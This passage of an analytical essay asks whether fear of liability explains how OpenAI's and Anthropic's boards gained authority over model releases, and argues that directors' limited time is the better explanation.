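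This silence is weak evidence about motives. A company that had weakened its board's authority to avoid lawsuits would have little reason to announce it, and a plaintiff could use the announcement in court. Companies also write public documents partly for regulators. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices match the new laws in California and the European Union.

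Changes in board authority suggest that fear of liability is not the main influence on these boards, since it would more likely have led them to take less authority over releases. OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter but later gained at least a veto, even though *Marchand* had already strengthened oversight claims and families had begun suing the company over deaths. In early 2026, Anthropic went from notifying its board of one difficult type of decision to requiring the board's approval, even though its approaching public listing would expose it to many more potential plaintiffs.

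Two companies are a small sample, and both have unusual structures that put safety in their founding purposes. Regulators also had leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because it needed them not to object to its reorganization. But OpenAI's committee had gained the power to delay releases more than a year before that agreement, and three weeks before Jennings began her review.

Directors' limited time is a simpler explanation that also fits the rules. OpenAI's executives brief the committee on major releases, and Anthropic requires board approval for only some decisions. A board worried mainly about liability would have little reason to divide its work this way, because the decisions Anthropic reserves for its directors are among the most likely to draw lawsuits.
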